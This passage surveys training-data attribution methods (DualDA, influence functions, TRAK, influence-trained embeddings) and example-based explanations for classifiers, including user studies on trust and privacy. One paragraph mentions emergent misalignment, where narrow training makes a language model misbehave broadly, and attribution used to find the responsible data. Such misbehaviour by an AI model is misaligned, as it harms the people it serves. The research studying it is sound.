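The perfect score for identical class follows from the construction. In the SVM, a training example has a positive weight only for its own class. ResNet's final features are averages of values that can't be negative, so the similarity between two images can't be negative. Only training images labelled "wolf" can therefore get a positive score for "wolf", whatever the network did. Representer points have the same property. An influence function can give a positive score to an image of another class because the inverse curvature can reverse the sign.

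To find mislabelled data, Yolcu and colleagues calculated each training example's attribution to its own prediction, or self-attribution. An example with a wrong label should get little support from similar examples, so the model fits it mainly because it is in the training set. A reviewer can then check labels in descending order of self-attribution. LiSSA, an early way of computing influence functions, would have taken about a year to do this calculation on AwA2. The cosine method cannot rank the examples because each has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself.

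The SVM could miss some mislabelled examples. If the encoder has memorised a wrong label so thoroughly that the example lies well beyond the margin, the example's weight and self-attribution are both zero. The good result on AwA2 shows that this was not common there. A builder could test for this by deliberately switching some labels, training the network for as long as usual, and counting how many of the switched examples rank near the top by self-attribution.

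In tests with misleading cues, DualDA, which uses last-layer features, identified the responsible training images perfectly, whereas the last-layer surrogate that Engel and colleagues tested in 2023 failed on photographs with a yellow square. Engel and colleagues compared features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector, while DualDA uses the plain inner product. If the cue mainly lengthened the vectors, that would explain the different results, but the networks, images and cues also differed. Testing both surrogates on one network would show whether the similarity measure is responsible.

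DualDA's results also depend on its parameter C, which controls how many training examples contribute as support vectors. Using few support vectors worked better for choosing a small training set, while using many was better for finding misleading cues. Yolcu and colleagues report that DualDA ranked in the top three on every measure for CIFAR-10 and on all but one for AwA2, but they chose C separately for each measure. A user with a new dataset has to choose C without seeing the scores. The comparison was also limited to a single training run, so TRAK could not benefit from averaging over independently trained networks as it did in Park and colleagues' tests.

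Yolcu and colleagues report that DualDA explains an image up to 11,000 times faster than the most efficient influence function, excluding preparation time. For 2,000 images with preparation included, it was 175 times faster on MNIST, 383 times on CIFAR-10 and 520 times on AwA2. Preparation is done only once, so a system that explains millions of decisions would get closer to the 11,000-fold speed-up, and an auditor with 20 disputed decisions would gain less. DualDA also used the least memory of the methods that store intermediate results.

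### Training an embedding to imitate influence

A newer approach calculates influence with a slow method for some inputs, then trains an encoder to reproduce the rankings. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* does this for image generators. Its slow method uses unlearning, which adjusts a trained generator to forget an image and measures what else changes. The encoder places images so that the most influential training images become near neighbours, which an ordinary search index can find in seconds. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of existing methods, 2,500 to 400,000 times faster. It tested the approach on medium-sized generators trained on the MSCOCO image collection and on Stable Diffusion, a large generator trained on LAION.

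The result looks like similarity search, but its distances are based on estimated influence rather than resemblance. Its accuracy depends on how well the slow method estimates influence and how well the fast encoder reproduces the slow method's results. Suppose the slow method finds 60 of the 100 images that matter most for a picture, and the fast encoder recovers 80% of whatever the slow method selects. If the encoder's misses are unrelated to the slow method's mistakes, the fast list contains about 48 of the 100. An evaluator should therefore test the fast list by retraining or unlearning, not just by checking that it agrees with the slow method.

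*Concept Influence* gains speed by looking for training data that affects a direction in the model's activations, rather than data that explains one output. The direction can be one that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on those activations) associates with an unwanted behaviour. A simpler variant scores training examples with the probe. It was more than ten times faster than influence functions and performed comparably on benchmarks for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a language model misbehave more widely. The approach is more useful to a developer asking which data made a model hostile in general than to someone disputing one decision.

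### Which method for which purpose

If a replacement wrapper made the decision, its own examples are the best evidence of how it did so, and an influence function can add an estimate of what the encoder learned. If the network made the decision, an SVM surrogate is a sensible first choice because it is fast and its agreement with the network is easy to check. Any claim about the effect of deleting training examples requires retraining for at least a sample of cases, whichever method proposed the examples.

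Researchers have run only some of the comparisons behind these recommendations. Yolcu and colleagues ran the broadest one, but they tested only image classifiers, did not include SOURCE or ASTRA, and left large language models to future work. No study appears to have tested a nearest-neighbour wrapper, an SVM surrogate and TRAK on the same text classifier, with the encoder retrained after each deletion.

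| Purpose | Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a deployed decision | Replacement wrapper | Which examples determined the wrapper's output? | Encoder, training set and control of the deployed system | One pass over the training set, then a search or lookup per input | Omits what the encoder learned from the same examples |
| | SVM surrogate | Which examples add up to an imitation of the network's score? | Encoder and training set | One fit, then milliseconds per input | Disagrees with the network on unusual inputs |
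| Find bad labels | Self-attribution by influence function | Which examples does the model fit mainly because of their own presence? | Weights, gradients and training set | A curvature estimate and a gradient per example | Mixes difficult but correct examples with wrong ones |
| | Self-attribution by SVM | Which examples lie near or inside the margin? | Encoder and training set | One fit | Can miss wrong labels that the encoder memorised |
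| Predict the effect of deletion | Influence function on one network | What would a small adjustment away from the example change? | Weights, gradients and training set | A curvature estimate, then gradient comparisons | Depends on damping and underestimates large deletions |
| | TRAK on several networks | What would retraining change on average? | The training procedure | Several training runs and projected gradients | May not describe the deployed network |
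| | Retraining | What does change after deletion? | The training procedure | Dozens to thousands of training runs | Random variation hides small effects |
| Retrieve precedents | Similarity search | Which examples resemble the input? | Any suitable encoder and the training set | One pass over the training set, then a search per input | Readers take resemblance for cause |
| | Embedding trained on influence | Which examples would a slower method rank highest? | The slower method's results for many inputs | One expensive training stage, then a search per input | Adds its own errors to those of the slower method |

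## Deciding which examples to show people, and how many

Someone has to read the training examples, whichever method selects them. Su and colleagues describe three options, which differ in how many examples the wrapper uses for a prediction and how many of those the explanation shows.

| Examples used | Examples shown | Instance from ToxiGen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant ones | All of them | All 1,800 statements in the "toxic" L-means cluster | Too many to read |
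| All relevant ones | A few | Three of those 1,800 | Incomplete, so nobody can recount the vote |
| A few | The same few | Three nearest neighbours, all shown | Possibly some accuracy |

The last option looks good for nearest neighbours. Su and colleagues found about the same accuracy for every k they tried from 1 to 9, so a builder could use three neighbours and show all three. But they expect a larger k to give better predictions in general.

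It suits decision trees less well, because smaller leaves require more thresholds. A tree with an average of five ToxiGen training examples per leaf would need 1,396 leaves, and reaching some of them would take at least 11 comparisons instead of three.

The number of examples is also a crude measure of how readable an explanation is. Su and colleagues suggest that three or five tweets may be manageable while a single scientific paper may be too much. For long documents, a builder might show only a passage from each example, but the choice of passage could mislead the reader.

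### Which few to show

If an explanation shows only some of the examples behind a prediction, Su and colleagues want them to be a representative sample of the full set. They suggest showing the closest examples for nearest neighbours, and the most central examples in the leaf or cluster for a tree or L-means. In each case, they also want the majority label of the examples shown to match the prediction.

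Requiring the examples shown to support the wrapper's prediction can make them less representative. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a sentence have the labels H B B H B, from nearest to furthest, where H is harmful and B is benign. The wrapper predicts "benign" by three votes to two. If there is room for only one example, the explanation has to skip the nearest neighbour and show the second. The reader then can't tell that the vote was close or that the nearest neighbour was labelled harmful.

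For the ToxiGen statement about government services, the condition would have removed a useful clue that the nearest-neighbour wrapper's prediction was wrong. The closest training statement was labelled "harmful", which contradicted that prediction. L-means made the opposite, correct prediction, and its closest example was the same training statement.

The drawback of central examples is that they are chosen for the leaf or cluster, not for the input, so everyone whose post lands in the same leaf gets the same list. In their illustrations, Su and colleagues instead show the member of the leaf or cluster closest to the input. This example is easier to compare with the disputed post, but they warn that it may be an outlier, and that users who take it for the whole explanation may come to trust a faulty model.

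A vote count would fix part of this problem. A single line such as "Of the 1,800 training examples behind this label, 1,671 are toxic" shows the disagreement that a short list leaves out. A builder could also always include the closest example with the opposite label, which gives the person disputing the decision something to argue from.

### Whether a few examples can explain a sum

Choosing which examples to show, and how many, is harder when the surrogate adds up contributions from the whole training set, because even the largest contributions may be a tiny part of the total. Suppose a logit of 6 comes from 5,000 images that contribute 0.0012 each on average. If the five largest contributions are 0.006 each, together they make up 0.03, or half a percent of the logit.

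In their 2023 experiments with gradient kernels, Engel and colleagues never saw a small number of training images dominate the sum, and the images with the highest scores contributed little compared with the rest. They conclude that showing the top few without the whole distribution is potentially misleading, and that explanation by example relies on the false assumption that a few examples account for most of a prediction (sparsity).

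The top few examples also leave out the contributions that count against other classes. The network misclassified one CIFAR-10 test image, an inflatable boat, as a frog. In the surrogate that used the trace kernel, cat images contributed more to the "cat" score than frog images did to the "frog" score, but images from other classes subtracted so much from the "cat" score that "frog" scored higher. A viewer who saw only the five strongest frog images would not learn this. Engel and colleagues report that some other misclassifications happened similarly, when strong similarities to two classes offset each other and left a third with the highest score.

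Part of their evidence against sparsity comes from plots of the contributions, in which the average for each class always lay between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They take this as a sign that no small group of images dominates. A distribution can pass this test even when one image matters a lot. If 4,999 images contribute 0.001 on average and one contributes 1.0, the total is about 6 and the average is 0.0012. That average could easily lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles, even though one image supplies a sixth of the logit. Reporting the share of the total that comes from the top 5, 50 and 500 images would be more direct.

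With support vector machines (SVMs), by contrast, as few as 0.1% of the animal photographs accounted for all of the attribution in tests by Yolcu and colleagues. In both cases, the number of examples depends on how the builder constructed the surrogate, so neither number is inherently the right one. For an SVM, it depends on the parameter C. Engel and colleagues attribute the even spread in their sums to rescaling the kernel, and they found a much narrower spread for most examples without it.

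The surrogate's outputs don't determine how many examples to show either, since different example weights can produce the same logits. Suppose a surrogate has one feature and a class weight of 1, and 1,000 training examples all have a feature value of 1. We can get that class weight by giving each example a weight of 0.001, or by giving one example a weight of 1 and the others zero, so the explanation could list 1,000 examples or only one. In general, if the feature vectors have d coordinates, a class weight vector built from the whole training set can also be built from at most d of the examples. For the animal photographs, d is 2,048.

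This sparsity is therefore a property of the surrogate. Retraining gives evidence about the network, or at least about networks trained the same way. The datamodel experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest an intermediate level of sparsity, where flipping a typical prediction requires deleting a couple of hundred training examples. Someone who shows the top five examples from an SVM can report what share of the SVM's score they account for, but would need separate evidence to say that the network relied on five examples.

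Engel and colleagues suggest using their kernels in a nearest-neighbour surrogate, which might recover a short explanation. The examples shown would then be the ones that determined the surrogate's output, but the builder would again choose how many to show by setting k.

### What people do with the examples

Su and colleagues did not run a user study to test whether wrapper explanations help people. They cite many earlier studies that found benefits from example-based explanations, and three in which people preferred other kinds of explanation. They discount those three because none of the example-based systems in them was faithful. But participants usually can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so unfaithfulness alone would not explain their preference.

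User studies measure several effects of an explanation, and one can occur without the others. An explanation may help people predict what the model will do (understanding), make them more willing to rely on it (trust), or help them make correct decisions more often when they use it (decision accuracy). Increasing trust without improving accuracy can be harmful, because people then accept more of the model's mistakes.

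*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiments. They built a twin system that retrieves the nearest training images to explain how a convolutional network classifies handwritten digits. In three studies, people judged right and wrong classifications, with or without the retrieved images, while the classifier's error rate varied from 3 to 60%. They rated how correct and reasonable individual classifications were, and how much they trusted the system overall.

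The examples made people rate the errors as less incorrect but had no other effect, including on trust. Trust fell once the error rate reached about 3%. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports similar results from two experiments with 349 participants in total, except that trust fell at 4%. The two papers use the same kind of system and probably share some experiments, so they should not count as five independent studies.

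The main result has two possible explanations. Seeing similar 9s from the training set may help people understand why a network mistook a badly written 4 for a 9, in which case "less incorrect" is a fair judgement. But the examples may also make people more lenient towards mistakes. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure whether people made better decisions.

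The difference matters in a moderation appeal. Suppose reviewers check 100 removed posts, 10 of which the system removed by mistake:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removals that reviewers reverse | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct removals that reviewers reverse | 3 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Reviewers' total errors | 6 | 6 |

In this hypothetical case, the reviewers are 94% accurate either way, but two more people do not get their posts restored. A trial of example-based explanations should therefore report how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes, separately from their overall accuracy.

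Other kinds of information can increase trust without such a benefit. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, studied 175 adults who compared the sizes of crowds and identified similar-looking animals with help from a machine-learning system. Four types of information about the system each increased trust in its recommendations. People also trusted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually performed correctly, even when they knew the system was not confident. The information may not have included training examples, so the results don't contradict those of Kenny and colleagues, but they are a reason not to treat higher trust as a success.

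According to Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, an early study by Cunningham and colleagues supported the idea that cases are convincing explanations, but researchers have run few user tests since. A convincing case may still be unfaithful to how the model made its prediction.

### When people and models disagree about similarity

Explaining a prediction by example also relies on people seeing why the example is relevant. Su and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that nearest neighbours in a ResNet's features may not match what people consider similar. Liu and colleagues also found that features closer to human judgements can be learned, and that these improved people's decisions. That improvement is more direct evidence about decision accuracy than any rating of trust.

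Using human-aligned features in a replacement wrapper would change its predictions as well as its explanations. Su and colleagues say this could reduce accuracy, though they say current evidence suggests otherwise. A builder could avoid the risk by leaving the wrapper unchanged and using the features only to choose which of its examples to display. If a leaf contains 872 statements, each has an equal vote, so showing the three that a person would find most similar is as faithful as showing any other three. This would be less appropriate for a weighted vote, because the most similar neighbours by human judgement might carry little weight.

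If the nearest examples seem irrelevant, the model may have learned a false association, like the BERT model that connected colour words with contradiction. Replacing those examples with more sensible-looking ones could hide the problem from developers. Developers and people who dispute decisions may therefore need different lists from the same wrapper.

### Private, offensive and bulky training data

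Su and colleagues state that explanation by example is impossible if the training data is private. A wrapper can still use private examples to make predictions and report vote counts, but a person disputing a decision would have to trust an auditor to inspect the examples. Licensed data may raise a similar problem, because permission to train on a text does not necessarily include permission to display it.

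ToxiGen largely avoids the privacy problem because GPT-3 wrote its statements, but a moderation system trained on its users' posts would face it. If each explanation lists five neighbours from the training set, someone who submits well-chosen sentences could in principle collect a training set the size of ToxiGen's in as few as 1,396 requests. A tree with eight leaves that always shows the same five central examples per leaf would reveal at most 40 examples.

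Offensive examples are a problem even when nobody's privacy is at stake. A complete explanation of a toxicity decision may consist almost entirely of insults. Su and colleagues mask the names of the targeted groups in their published examples. In one pair, the test statement describes a masked group as very hostile, and the nearest training example describes a masked group as not normal. Masking makes the pair less hurtful to read, but readers can't tell whether both statements are about the same group, which is one of the first things someone contesting the decision would want to check. A system could hide the name by default and reveal it on request.

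Storage is a smaller obstacle for datasets of this size. DeBERTa-large produces 1,024 numbers per sentence, so at four bytes each the feature vectors take up about 29 megabytes for ToxiGen and 2.3 gigabytes for e-SNLI. A nearest-neighbour wrapper needs all of these vectors to predict. For a tree or L-means, Su and colleagues suggest selecting a representative subset for each leaf or cluster in advance and storing only that. This saves space, but the system can no longer show the examples closest to a particular input, and nobody can recount the votes unless the full training set is kept elsewhere.
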